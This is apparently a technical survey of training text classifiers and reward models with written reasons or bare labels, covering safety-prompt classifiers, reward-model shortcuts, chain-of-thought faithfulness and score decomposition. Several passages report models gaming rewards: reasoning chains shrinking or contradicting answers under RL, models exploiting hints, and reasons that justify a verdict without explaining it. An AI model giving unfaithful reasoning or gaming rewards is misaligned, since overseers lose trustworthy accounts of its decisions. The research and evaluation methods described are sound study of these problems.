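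The third source is the model's own successful attempts, an approach that *STaR* (2022) introduced. The model writes a chain and a label for each item, and software keeps the chain only if the label is correct. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples with the usual loss for a chain and its label.

When the model gets an item wrong, *STaR* shows it the correct answer and asks it to justify that answer. The cycle then repeats with the improved model.

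This filter works poorly when there are only two labels, as *STaR* acknowledges. Suppose a model reasons soundly about 60 of 100 listings and guesses on the other 40. Half of the guesses will be right, so 20 of the 80 chains that pass the filter will be unsound. With 120 labels, only about one in 180 of the chains that pass would be unsound.

Repeated sampling makes the filter stricter. *GenCLS++* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) asked DeepSeek-R1 about each training item three times and kept its reasoning only if all three answers were correct. If the guesses in the example were independent, this would cut the share of worthless chains among those kept from one in four to one in 13. But a model that leans towards "safe" will repeat the same guess, so the real improvement would be smaller.

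Many builders avoid the problem by showing the teacher model the correct label before it writes the reason. The reason then nearly always agrees with the label, but the teacher generates it to justify a label it did not work out itself. Alderete and colleagues cite work by Lee and colleagues (2026) in which training on reasoning chains written this way lowered accuracy by up to 27 points on the hardest problems.

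### Before the label or after it

If the reason follows the label, the loss for an example becomes

$$-\log p(Y \mid X) - \log p(R \mid X, Y)$$

The first term is the ordinary label-only loss. The reason can't influence the label at test time, but learning to write it changes the weights that produce the label. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* gets a similar effect by treating labels and reasons as separate tasks. In both cases, the finished classifier can output a label without writing a reason.

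Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling Reasoning Ability from Large Language Models with Adaptive Thinking*, found that a model trained to give the label before the reason was at least 50 times faster in use. They also expected it to be more accurate, since an error in the reason can't affect a label the model has already given. They tested both orders with GPT2-Large and T5-Large on 12 sets of reasoning questions. With each model, giving the label first did better on nine sets and worse on two.

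On common-sense questions, GPT2-Large scored 56.4% when it answered before reasoning, 35.0% when it reasoned first, and 52.7% after training on answers alone. On the GSM8K maths problems, reasoning first did slightly better, at 7.0% to 6.6%, but both scores are too low to be useful. These are small, old models that write poor reasoning, so they have more to gain than a modern model from giving an answer that doesn't depend on it.

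Chen and colleagues also suggest that putting a reason after the answer makes training concentrate on hard examples. They argue that a model about to answer wrongly will tend to generate a reason for the wrong answer, so it will give the teacher's reason a low probability, which raises the loss. Their loss curves show a growing gap between items the model got right and items it got wrong. But during training the correct answer comes before the reason, so the model is never continuing from its own wrong answer. The gap may instead arise because items that are hard to answer also have reasons that are hard to predict.

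*GenCLS++* tests a larger model, Qwen2.5 with seven billion weights, on naming the type of edit between two versions of a sentence, a task chosen because it calls for more comparison than most classification does. After supervised training, the model scored 76.7% when it gave the label before a short reason, 71.4% when it gave the reason first, and 57.4% when it wrote a long passage of thinking before the reason and the label.

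Putting a reason after the label probably hurt performance. In the same comparison, a model trained on labels alone scored about the same, at 76.6%, even though the prompt asked for a label and a reason, which it had never seen in training. In the main experiment, where the prompt matched the training, label-only training scored 82.7%.

Switching the order of label and reason between training and use can hurt performance more than the choice of order itself. The model trained to give the label first fell from 76.7% to 57.1% when the prompt asked it to reason first. The model trained to reason first fell from 71.4% to 64.6% when it had to give the label first. A developer who wants only the label in use should therefore put the reason after the label in training.

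*Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2024) also found that reasons after the label worked better than reasons before it. But training on reasons doesn't help every model. When Lin and colleagues removed the reasons from their training data, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 51.1% to 45.9% and Granite-3.1-8B from 38.1% to 33.0%, while Ministral-8B rose from 44.0% to 51.8%. They recommend trying direct answers first, which is sensible because it takes little effort.

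They also paired reasons with wrong answers, and accuracy dropped by 13 to 24 points. They interpret this as evidence that the student model learns the consistency between a reason and its answer. But training on wrong answers would lower accuracy even without reasons, so the test can't distinguish the effect of the inconsistency from the effect of the wrong answers.

### A matched comparison on safety prompts

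Most of these experiments change several things at once, but Alderete and colleagues designed theirs to isolate the effect of the training target. They used a decoder and an encoder, each with about 400 million weights, that were originally trained on the same data with the same tokenizer. They then trained both to label prompts as safe or unsafe, using the same 29,095 examples. To see how much results varied by chance, they repeated the training 15 times for each combination of target and method, except those with reasons, which they repeated nine times.

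Ministral 3 8B, a prompted model with eight billion weights, wrote the reasons after seeing each prompt and its human label. For a question about local traffic, it wrote that the user wanted travel information, "a neutral, contextually appropriate inquiry about public infrastructure". The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of recall on safe prompts and recall on unsafe prompts, for 1,709 test prompts from the same source.

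| Model and target | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Decoder, classification head | 78.0% | 80.8% |
| Decoder, label token | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| Decoder, label token and then a reason | 82.7% | 82.6% |
| Encoder, classification head | 82.6% | 84.6% |

Switching from a classification head to a label token changed accuracy by less than a point, which could easily be chance. Adding a reason after the label raised the LoRA decoder's accuracy by 4.0 points, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 5.4. Under full fine-tuning the gain was 1.3 points, and the interval just included zero.

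Alderete and colleagues had expected a longer target to be harder for LoRA, which trains far fewer weights, and they don't know why it helped LoRA more. The encoder with an ordinary head matched or beat every decoder, so a builder who needs only labels could get the same improvement by switching to the encoder.

Part of the 4.0 points may come from a badly tuned baseline. When the team retrained the LoRA decoder on labels alone at half the learning rate, it scored 80.4% instead of 78.7%. Training on reasons as well adds only 2.3 points over that baseline. The model trained with reasons might also improve at a lower learning rate, but the team didn't retrain it, so it is unknown how large the gain would be if both models were well tuned.

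All six authors list an affiliation with Fiddler AI, a company that sells software for monitoring AI systems and so has a commercial interest in classifiers like these. They chose their main analyses before the runs, and several results are unfavorable to small trained classifiers, particularly on prompts from other sources.

### Prompts from other sources

The team tested the same models on three other collections. The first contains synthetic prompts, many disguised to get past a safety filter. The second contains real messages to a chatbot, and the third has 15,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, like the question about killing a Python process. The first two columns below show balanced accuracy, and the last shows how many harmless prompts the model wrongly flagged.

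| Model | Synthetic prompts | Chatbot messages | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LoRA decoder, label token | 55.7% | 76.8% | 66.0% |
| LoRA decoder, label and then a reason | 69.0% | 84.5% | 29.1% |
| Encoder with a head, full fine-tuning | 69.6% | 82.4% | 27.1% |
| Prompted 8B model, label token | 77.7% | 80.2% | 2.6% |

Here the reasons made a much larger difference than on familiar prompts. They more than halved the false alarms, while the share of toxic prompts caught in a separate set rose from 81.8% to 88.4%. The LoRA decoder also lost less accuracy when the team put the familiar test prompts into capitals, dropping 8 points with reasons and 16 without.

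False alarms varied widely between training runs, so the 95% interval for the reduction is 24 to 50 points. Under full fine-tuning, the drop from 45.7% to 34.2% was too noisy to count as a finding. Someone who trains just one model with reasons and one without could easily see a misleading difference.

Without any training on the task, the prompted 8B model flagged only 2.6% of the harmless prompts, but it scored 76.8% on the familiar prompts, lower than every trained model. It is about 20 times larger than the others, and some of the test prompts may have been in its training data. It also wrote the reasons used to train the student, so some of the student's improvement may come from the larger model's knowledge of the prompts. Even so, choosing a classifier by its score on the familiar prompts alone would have meant choosing one that flags more harmless questions, such as how to kill a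 process.

### What the words contribute

Training on reasons could improve the labels because of the reasons' content, or because a longer target changes how training proceeds. To test which explanation was right, Alderete and colleagues replaced the reasons with other text and retrained the LoRA decoder.

| Text after the label | Accuracy on familiar prompts | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
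| None | 78.7% | 66.0% |
| The same sentence every time | 78.2% | 58.1% |
| A reason for another prompt, with any label | 80.3% | 44.3% |
| A reason for another prompt with the same label | 81.1% | 40.7% |
| The prompt's own reason | 82.7% | 29.1% |

The fixed sentence was as long as an average reason but didn't improve accuracy, so extra length alone doesn't cause the gain. The model learned that sentence within a few hundred steps, and from then on the sentence added almost nothing to the loss. The borrowed reasons stayed unpredictable until the end of training, and they recovered 42% or 60% of the gain, depending on whether their labels could differ.

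The better-tuned baseline scores 80.4%, the same as the model trained on reasons borrowed from prompts with any label and within a point of the model trained on reasons borrowed from prompts with the same label. The apparent benefit of borrowed reasons could therefore be largely due to learning rate. The model trained on each prompt's own reason still scores clearly higher.

In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) at Amazon trained a Mistral model with seven billion weights to rate conversations from 1 to 5 on how natural, complete and relevant they were. Training on explanations as well as ratings reduced the test loss on the ratings in all 18 combinations of dataset and quality rated. For naturalness, they also replaced the explanations with random words, and some of these versions still beat training on ratings alone. This seems at first to contradict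 the idea that the content of the explanations matters.

The effect of the random words depended on their source. Words drawn from the real explanations helped on every test set, and helped more when they came from explanations for the same rating. Words drawn from a dictionary did about as well as no explanation, or slightly worse, on three of the seven test sets. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, the mean squared error was 0.0184 with ratings alone, 0.0170 with shuffled words from the explanations and 0.0126 with the real explanations.

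The two studies mostly agree. In both, real reasons worked best, text borrowed from items with the same label came next, and text unrelated to the task did little or nothing. Wadhwa and colleagues' results, as Alderete and colleagues describe them, also fit this pattern. Shuffling the words within each item's own reason kept most of the benefit, and so did a few words linking the input to the label. A reason may work largely as a list of words that mark which parts of the text matter.

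Dictionary words helped on some of Shah and colleagues' test sets, but the fixed sentence did not improve accuracy for Alderete and colleagues. Shah and colleagues suggest that random words act as noise that prevents overfitting, whereas a sentence the model can memorise would not. This explanation is plausible, but the studies also differ in model size, task and measure of success, and nobody has tried dictionary words on the safety prompts.

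Explanations don't need to be long to improve accuracy. Shah and colleagues found that 25 to 50 words worked nearly as well as 150.

### Better labels don't make the reasons true

If training on shuffled words or on reasons written for other prompts can improve a classifier, better accuracy is no evidence that the reasons explain its decisions. A team that saw accuracy rise from 78.7% to 82.7% after adding reasons couldn't conclude from this that the model now understands the policy and is stating the grounds for its decisions. The same rise would occur if learning the reasons had improved the hidden state in ways that the generated sentence doesn't describe.

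For example, the model trained on reasons borrowed from prompts with any label scored higher than the original label-only model, but its reasons didn't explain why one prompt was safe and another wasn't. It produced roughly one distinct reason for every 100 test prompts, and for at least 94% of prompts, the reason it gave also appeared elsewhere with the opposite label.

Reasons can also look much better than this without being faithful. For the models trained on each prompt's own reason, Alderete and colleagues hid the words that named the label and had a separate classifier predict the model's verdict from the rest. It was right about 97.6% of the time for LoRA and 97.4% for full fine-tuning, so the reasons almost always match the verdicts. But the model writes the verdict first and can use it when writing the reason. A reason defending a wrong verdict would pass this test as easily as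 one defending a correct verdict.

Shah and colleagues offer evidence from a model's layers that training on explanations changes how it decides. They read word probabilities from each layer, much as the logit lens does. In the model trained on explanations, these probabilities were more spread out late in the network and usually more concentrated in the final layer. They interpret this as more thorough deliberation before a decision. But a model that has learned to write explanations may instead just spread probability over more words until the last layer. The measurement can't distinguish these possibilities, and it doesn't compare the content of any explanation with the computation behind a rating.

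A moderation team can still use a reason that the model writes after the label. The team can have the model write reasons for blocked messages only, and if a reason misdescribes the message, the team has good grounds to review the decision. It should present the reason to users as a description of the message and the policy, not as a record of how the classifier reached its decision.

### Rewarding correct labels

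Supervised training has the model imitate a written target. Reinforcement learning has it write its own output, scores the result and makes high-scoring outputs more likely. When the score depends only on the label, training tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(R,Y) \sim p(\cdot \mid X)}\left[\mathbf{1}(Y = y)\right]$$

which is the probability that the model ends with the correct label $y$. The chain $R$ matters only through the label that follows it. A false chain that ends in the right label earns as much as a sound one.

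In *GenCLS++*, He and colleagues used this reward and, when they asked for reasoning, added a second reward for following the requested format. The table shows accuracy on the sentence edits after reinforcement learning, by starting model and output order at test time.

| Starting model | Label first | Reason first |
|---|---:|---:|
| No fine-tuning | 53.3% | 62.3% |
| Fine-tuned on reasons followed by labels | 77.1% | 79.5% |
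| Fine-tuned on labels alone | 85.9% | 85.6% |

The model that did best was trained on labels alone and answered without reasoning first. When models did write reasons, those reasons got shorter and shorter during training. He and colleagues conclude that classification doesn't need explicit reasoning.

The table supports a narrower conclusion, that reasoning first is unnecessary but does little harm once the model has learned the labels. It lowered that model's score by only 0.2 points. In models that hadn't learned the labels beforehand, reasoning first did better. The choice of starting model affected the score far more than the order did. Reinforcement learning added only about 0.4 to 1.2 points to the best supervised model on the four public datasets, so a builder may reasonably decide to skip it.

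The shrinking reasons are a warning for anyone who wants to inspect the model's chain of thought. Rewarding correct labels does nothing to preserve a chain that the model doesn't need. Even if the chain remains, it may stop agreeing with the answer. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied this mismatch in vision-language models, which answer questions about images.

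Researchers trained a model with seven billion weights on questions about counting and spatial relations. A correct answer in the right format earned a reward of 1, and the format alone earned 0.1. Periodically, another language model checked whether the conclusion of each chain of reasoning matched the final answer. Accuracy rose during training, but the share of outputs that passed this check generally fell. In moderation, the equivalent failure would be a chain of reasoning that concludes "this listing breaks the policy", followed by the label "safe".

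Zhao and colleagues call this consistency "faithfulness", but note that their sense is weaker than Jacovi and Goldberg's, because a chain can agree with the answer without having produced it. Still, a chain that contradicts the answer can't be a good account of it, so the decline is a problem under either definition. Results varied widely between training runs, sometimes by more than the effect of changing the training data. Some commercial models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave much more consistent answers in the same tests, so the problem isn't inevitable.

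The team then rewarded an answer only if it was correct and the chain of reasoning supported it. This kept the answers consistent with the reasoning, but it worked less well when combined with another remedy, adding hints to some training questions. The hints were captions or opening thoughts, some correct and some misleading. On their own, they had made the model better at ignoring misleading captions. When the consistency reward was added, the model learned to collect easy rewards by following the correct hints, and didn't learn to tell good hints from bad.

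A consistency reward also doesn't ensure that the reasoning chain produces the label. A model could arrive at "unsafe" as soon as it reads the listing, then write a chain to match and receive the full reward. A builder therefore still has to insert mistakes into the chains and check whether the labels change.

### What each target buys

The accuracy figures below come from different tasks and models, so they are comparable only within a row.

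| Training target | Accuracy | What a reader can inspect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label alone, from a head or as a label token | Within a point of each other in Alderete and colleagues' test | No written reason | Needs only labels; one pass per message |
| Label, then reason | Up 2.3 to 4.0 points with LoRA on safety prompts; no clear gain on sentence edits | A post-hoc reason, available on request | A reason for every training example; no delay to the label |
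| Label and reason as separate tasks | Beat a much larger prompted model with 80% of the data on one benchmark | A post-hoc reason, if the builder keeps that task | Much the same as for a label followed by a reason |
| Reason, then label | 5 points below label first on sentence edits; slightly ahead on some arithmetic | A chain that can affect the label, which a tester can edit | A reason for every training example; every label waits for the chain |
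| Reward for correct labels, direct answer | 85.9% on sentence edits, the best result there | No written reason | Expensive training; fast in use |
| Reward for correct labels, with a chain | 85.6% on sentence edits after label training | A chain that may shrink or contradict the label | Expensive training; slow in use |
| Reward for correct labels and consistent chains | Tested on images, not on text classification | A chain that agrees with the label but may not have produced it | A second model to check chains during training; slow in use |

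## Testing transfer to judgments that need reasoning

Training on reasons reduced mistakes on unfamiliar safety prompts, but deciding whether a prompt is safe rarely takes many steps. A builder may also want to know whether a bare-label classifier can judge a proof, a long argument or a policy with nested exceptions, especially if most of its training examples were simpler.

Reward models, which score a chatbot's responses, are a good test case. Developers use the scores to train the chatbot or to pick the best of several answers. A scalar reward model computes the score with a head that outputs a single number, while a generative reward model writes its judgment as text, usually after written reasoning. Researchers have trained both kinds to make the same judgments, sometimes from the same base model.

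### Learning from pairs

Most training data for reward models consist of pairs of responses to the same request, with a label for the one people preferred. The head gives each response a score $s$, and the Bradley–Terry model turns the difference into a probability that the preferred response wins:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_{\text{preferred}} - s_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

The loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the predicted probability that the correct response is the better one. Suppose a user asks for a proof that two odd numbers add up to an even number. One response proves it and scores 1.2, while the other only tries three examples and scores 0.4. The difference of 0.8 gives the proof a probability of 0.69 and a loss of 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. The gradient on the score difference has size $1 - p$, so it is more than twice as large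 in the second case.

Adding 10 to both scores would leave the loss unchanged. The scores therefore rank responses to the same request, but a score of 1.2 may mean something different for another request. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends treating scores as relative unless someone has checked their calibration. A moderation team that needs one threshold for every message would have to check calibration first.

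### Shortcuts that separate the training pairs

A head can lower its loss by using any difference that separates preferred responses from rejected ones. If the preferred response is longer in 80 of 100 pairs, the head can get 80 right by measuring length. A head that does this will choose a three-page proof with a false step over a correct four-line proof.

In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found an extreme case in Skywork Reward Preference 80K, a widely used training set. In about 30% of the data, mostly maths and code, the rejected responses consistently contained a stray formatting marker that the preferred ones lacked. A head could learn to spot the marker without learning any maths. The team removed that part of the data before training their own model.

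Ordinary test pairs from the same source would contain the same marker, so the head would score well on them. To expose a shortcut, a test set needs pairs in which the cue points to the wrong response. RM-Bench creates such pairs by varying style and making subtle changes to content. INF-ORM, a scalar model with 70 billion weights, scored 99.1% on the reasoning part of RewardBench, an older test, but only 65.6% on maths in RM-Bench. Across all subjects in RM-Bench, it scored 91.8% on the easy items and 44.8% on the hard ones, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

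Style can also mislead generative judges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted to judge the same hard items, scored 45.9%. But heads may have an additional weakness. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the mismatch between a base model's original task of predicting words and the task of producing a score can make the model less robust on unfamiliar data. Consistent with this, Yang and colleagues found that adding a text loss beside the head helped most on pairs from a different source.

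### Long answers and mathematical reasoning

*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 scalar models and six generative judges on long responses. The reasoning part has 458 pairs of maths solutions, one correct and one incorrect, averaging about 6,000 tokens each. The other parts cover open questions, answers based on retrieved documents, chat and writing. In those, the model must pick the best of four responses, and other language models supplied the preferences.

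On maths, the scalar models scored between 65.3% and 78.7%, with a median of 69.3%. The generative judges scored between 70.3% and 90.2%. Huang and colleagues conclude that a classifier without a chain of thought can use only statistical features, which limits it to about 70%.

Their own results don't support such a limit. The best scalar model, Skywork-Reward-V2 with three billion weights, scored 78.7%, ahead of four of the six generative judges, including GPT-4.1 at 78.4%. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash exceeded 90%. The test has 458 pairs, so each figure has a margin of error of about four points.

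The scalar models also scored each solution separately, while the generative judges read both and chose one. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had to score each solution separately, its accuracy fell from 90.2% to 64.9%, and GPT-4.1's fell from 78.4% to 62.0%. Part of the drop came from ties, since generative judges often gave both solutions the same score and this counted as an error. Even so, some of the generative judges' advantage may come from comparing solutions side by side rather than from reasoning.

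In the main results, the best scalar model beat the best generative judge on the other four parts. In a separate test, the team planted false or harmful statements in responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. GPT-4o missed more of them as the responses got longer, especially those in the middle, but length affected a scalar model with eight billion weights much less. This test measures careful reading more than multi-step reasoning, and it covers only two models.

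### A judge trained to reason first

RM-R1 is a generative reward model that compares two responses in writing and then names the better one. For maths and code, it first solves the problem itself. For other requests, it first writes a list of weighted criteria. When it compared two answers about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, it gave accuracy 40% of the weight and rejected the longer answer, which included symptoms not typical of the disease.

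Training starts with about 8,700 written judgments for the model to imitate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the first drafts. It chose the wrong response about a quarter of the time, and in those cases OpenAI's o3 wrote a new judgment after seeing the right answer. Reinforcement learning on 64,000 pairs follows, with a reward of 1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one. Other versions of RM-R1 start from models that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output, so they skip the imitation stage. The table compares two of these with scalar models. RMB, a third benchmark, covers 49 kinds of everyday and safety-related requests.

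| Model | RewardBench | RMB | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, maths only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| INF-ORM, scalar, 70B | 95.1% | 70.5% | 70.9% | 65.6% |
| RM-R1, 32B | 90.9% | 69.8% | 83.9% | 91.8% |
| Skywork-Reward, scalar, 8B | 92.5% | 69.3% | 70.1% | 60.6% |
| RM-R1, 7B | 80.1% | 55.1% | 72.4% | 83.9% |

RM-R1 beats the scalar models on maths by more than 20 points at both sizes. The scalar models do better on RewardBench and RMB, by more than 12 points at the smaller size. But the base models differ, and those used for these versions of RM-R1 had already trained on 800,000 reasoning examples, so much of the skill at maths may have come from them.

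Chen, Li and colleagues also compared the methods more fairly by using a single base model, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion weights. Training on labels alone gave 90.9% on RewardBench, 75.4% on RM-Bench and 65.9% on RMB. The full RM-R1 training gave 91.4%, 79.1% and 73.0%. Reasoning helped on every benchmark, but the gain was almost twice as large on RMB's everyday requests as on RM-Bench, which they consider the most demanding in reasoning.

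This comparison shows a benefit from the whole training method, which included judgments written by stronger models. It doesn't show that a head transfers badly, because the model trained on labels alone had no head and generated its choice as text.

### Reasoning text as a hidden variable

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, compared several reward models trained from the same four-billion-weight Qwen3 model on the same 43,201 items. One of them, LatentRM, writes an evaluation first but takes its final score from a head.

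A generator reads the request and all the responses, then writes criteria, comments and a mark from 0 to 10 for each response. A second copy of the model, with a head that outputs a single number, reads all of this. The head computes each response's score from the hidden state just before the written mark.

The data contain people's rankings but no correct evaluations, so LatentRM treats the evaluation as a hidden variable. Write $x$ for the request and responses, $y$ for the human ranking and $z$ for an evaluation. The goal is to make the human ranking probable on average over the evaluations the generator might write. Training works with a lower bound on this:

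$$\log \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[p(y \mid x, z)\right] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log p(y \mid x, z)\right]$$

The generator writes eight evaluations for each item. Training makes an evaluation more likely if the head ranks the responses better when given that evaluation than it does on average across the item's evaluations. Suppose there were only two evaluations, and the head gave the correct ranking a probability of 0.9 with the first and 0.5 with the second. The logarithms of these probabilities are −0.11 and −0.69, which average −0.40, so the first evaluation gets an advantage of 0.29 and the second gets −0.29. Meanwhile, the head learns from the preference loss, extended from pairs to longer rankings.

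The table gives results on familiar data and on two benchmarks from other sources. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. PPE Correctness contains hard questions with checkable answers.

| Model | Familiar data, Kendall's tau | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard items | PPE Correctness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Scalar | 0.718 | 75.7% | 61.6% | 65.8% |
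| Generative, prompted only | 0.534 | 77.8% | 66.7% | 67.2% |
| Generative, trained | 0.611 | 81.3% | 75.9% | 64.0% |
| LatentRM | 0.759 | 82.8% | 81.3% | 72.1% |

The scalar model beat the trained generative model on familiar data but scored lower on RM-Bench. Nearly all of that gap came from the harder items, since both models scored about 86% on the easy ones. The gap is the best evidence here that a scalar head relies more on surface cues, and it appeared even though the team had removed the 40% of the data that simple text features predicted most easily.

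Results on PPE were mixed. The scalar model scored lower than the other trained model on maths questions (76.1% against 85.6%), but higher on code (59.5% against 50.0%) and on following instructions (64.1% against 52.3%). The untrained model had a higher average score than either, so training on preferences had made both worse at these questions overall. All these results come from a single training run per model.

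LatentRM did best overall, but its objective rewards an evaluation only for improving the head's ranking, not for being clear or true. A required layout keeps the text in recognisable sections, but the published algorithm has no penalty for drifting from the original model's wording. Over a long training run, the generator could learn phrases that help the head but mean little to a person.

When the written marks ranked the responses wrongly, the final scores from LatentRM's head often ranked them correctly. Lee, Bai and colleagues present this as a strength, since the head does more than copy the marks. But it is a problem for a reader, because the response rated higher in the text may get the lower score.

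The evaluation could still be partly faithful. The generator never sees the correct ranking, so it can't simply write a defence of that ranking, and the text can affect the score because it comes first. The paper doesn't measure the text's readability or test the effect of editing it. Paraphrasing the text and planting mistakes in it, as Lanham and colleagues did, would be a good way to check whether the score depends on the text's meaning.

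### What the comparisons leave unequal

The strongest claim about format would be that a bare label transfers badly because the model couldn't reason first. A builder can conclude this only if the models being compared are otherwise equal.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*. They trained a head and a reasoning judge from the same 14-billion-weight model to decide whether solutions to exam questions in 14 subjects were correct. The reasoning judge did better overall and on medical and legal questions from other sources. But it was trained on examples written by a larger model, QwQ-32B, and at test time it averaged the results of ten chains per solution. The judge took 0.0571 seconds per solution, compared with 0.0005 for the head.

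| Comparison | Base model | Training data | View of the responses | Computation per judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form RewardBench | Different | Different | Different | Different |
| RM-R1 against labels alone, 32B | Same | Same pairs, plus written judgments for RM-R1 | Same | Far more for RM-R1 |
| LatentRM's scalar and generative baselines | Same | Same | Scalar model saw one response at a time | Far more for the generative model |
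| Exam solutions in 14 subjects | Same | Same solutions, plus written reasoning for the judge | Same | 114 times as much for the judge |

None of these comparisons gives the head an equal amount of computation. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) points out that a team choosing the best of several answers could use the compute a head saves to generate more answers. A team classifying messages could use it to run a larger model.

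If missing steps were the main problem, heads should also fall further behind as solutions get longer, but the exam results show little sign of this. Lee, Lee and colleagues measured how much each judge improved on taking the most common answer. Across the 14 subjects, the correlation between that improvement and the average number of steps was 0.32 for the head and 0.40 for the reasoning judge.

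It was −0.61 for another reasoning judge, which marked the steps in order and stopped at the first error. That judge rejected solutions that recovered from a mistake, and filtering had removed many long examples from its training data. A poorly designed reasoning chain can therefore transfer worse than no chain.

The team also tested whether the head used the steps at all. They took maths solutions that recovered from an error and replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions. The head's performance dropped significantly, so it wasn't just detecting correct answers. It may still have been detecting incoherent text without checking any of the maths.

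Other matched results support a general advantage for reasoning more than a specific benefit to transfer. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* lists nine comparisons from two studies in which both kinds of model shared a base. The reasoning judge scored higher in all nine, by 2 to 8 points on familiar kinds of problem and 3 to 9 on unfamiliar ones. In *GRAM* (2025), the head did better on familiar data and the generative model did better on unfamiliar data. LatentRM's baselines showed the same pattern on RM-Bench but not on PPE. But *GRAM* describes reasoning as an optional addition to a generative model, so the generative model's advantage on unfamiliar data may come partly from keeping the original vocabulary output.

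The evidence is good reason to distrust a head on unfamiliar maths until someone has tested it there. It doesn't show that every head fails on multi-step judgments, or that reasoning is the only remedy.

### Running a transfer test

The marketplace with its policy on prescription medicine could run such a test before choosing a format. The same procedure works for other classifiers.

1. **Hold out whole sources.** A random split leaves the same sellers and phrases in training and test data. Keep back some sellers, some types of medicine and one entire product category, and report each result separately. Even small changes can matter. The survey cites work by Levine and colleagues in which replacing some words in the responses with random ones lowered a reward model's accuracy from 72.3% to 65.7%.

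2. **Grade items by the number of steps.** Have people count how many rules and exceptions they need to reach each label, before they see any model's output. Text length is a poor substitute, since a long listing may need only one rule. If the head falls further behind as the count rises, missing steps are a plausible cause. If the gap stays constant, look for another explanation, such as knowledge borrowed from a teacher model.

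3. **Make surface cues useless.** Write pairs of listings that differ only in a decisive fact, such as whether a pharmacy sells tramadol to veterinary practices or to anyone. Balance length and formatting across labels at every step count. Then train a simple model on length, punctuation and formatting alone. If it beats chance, the test set still contains a shortcut. Builders can also look for cues in the weights of the head, but this check needs only the data.

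4. **Match the models.** Train a head, a label token and a reasoning version from the same base model on the same items, and let each see the same information at once. If a stronger model writes the reasoning, include a version that learns from that model's labels alone.

5. **Include the untrained model.** Prompt the base model to answer both directly and with a chain. On PPE, this baseline beat both the scalar and the generative model that training had produced.

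6. **Record the computation.** Count tokens and seconds per decision, then give the head a comparable budget by using a larger model or averaging several heads.

7. **Measure ranking as well as accuracy.** For moderation, report AUROC and recall at the false-positive rate the service will use. For choosing among responses, test with the real number of candidates. A model that picks the right answer over a wrong one 90% of the time would beat three wrong answers only 73% of the time if its errors were independent. According to the same survey, the correlation between scores on some pairwise benchmarks and success at picking the best of many responses ranged from −0.4 to 0.4.

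8. **Repeat the training.** Run each version at least three times and give a margin of error for each step count. With 100 items at a given count, a result near 70% is uncertain by about nine points either way, so a small test can detect only a large failure.

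## Tracing a score along the direction of the classification head

A transfer test can show that a classifier fails on certain listings, but not what it relied on when it failed. If the classifier outputs only labels, the easiest place to look for this is its weights. A builder can split the score into parts and see which layers they came from, without further training.

### Why the logit lens needs an unembedding

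The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020), applying the unembedding partway through a 48-layer version of GPT-2. This often gave sensible guesses at the next word. After "model with 175", for example, the middle layers favoured "million", though the final prediction was a comma. The lens works because the layers add to the same residual stream and so tend to share one coordinate system. It would fail on a model that rotated its vectors at every layer, even if that model computed the same answers.

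The lens is therefore unreliable on some models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, according to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). The tuned lens adds a trained correction for each layer, but it still turns the hidden state into words.

Replacing the unembedding with a classification head removes the last step of both tools. A builder could copy the unembedding back from the original model, but the tools would then show predictions of the next word, which have no fixed relation to the head's score. For the amoxicillin listing, the most likely next word might be "Contact" at every layer while the score moved from "safe" to "unsafe".

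The remedy is to use the head's weights instead, as Nadaf's library does. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023) did this with image classifiers in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*. They multiplied the hidden state of each image patch by the classifier's class vectors, and the correct class rose in the ranking from layer to layer. Some patches also indicated the correct class in images the model misclassified. A model can therefore contain information about a class that doesn't determine the label it gives.

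### Splitting the score

A head with one output computes the score $s = w \cdot h + b$, where $w$ is its weight vector. The final hidden state $h$ is the sum of the embedding $x$ and the output of every layer, so the score splits in the same way:

$$s = b + w \cdot x + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left(w \cdot \text{attention}_l + w \cdot \text{feedforward}_l\right)$$

Each dot product is one component's contribution, positive if the component pushes the hidden state in the direction of $w$ and negative if it pushes the other way. A model with 32 layers has 65 contributions, and together with $b$ they add up exactly to the score.

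With two classes, the softmax probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so the direction to use is

$$w = w_{\text{unsafe}} - w_{\text{safe}}$$

With more than two classes, the builder picks two and asks why the model scored one higher than the other. When the model outputs a label token, $w$ is the difference between the unembedding's rows for "unsafe" and "safe". The split doesn't work for a head with a nonlinear layer, because that head has no single direction.

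Suppose a model has one layer and a hidden state of two numbers. Its head has the weights (2, 1) for "unsafe" and (−1, 2) for "safe", so $w$ is (3, −1).

| Component | Output | Contribution |
|---|---:|---:|
| Embedding | (1, 2) | 3 − 2 = 1 |
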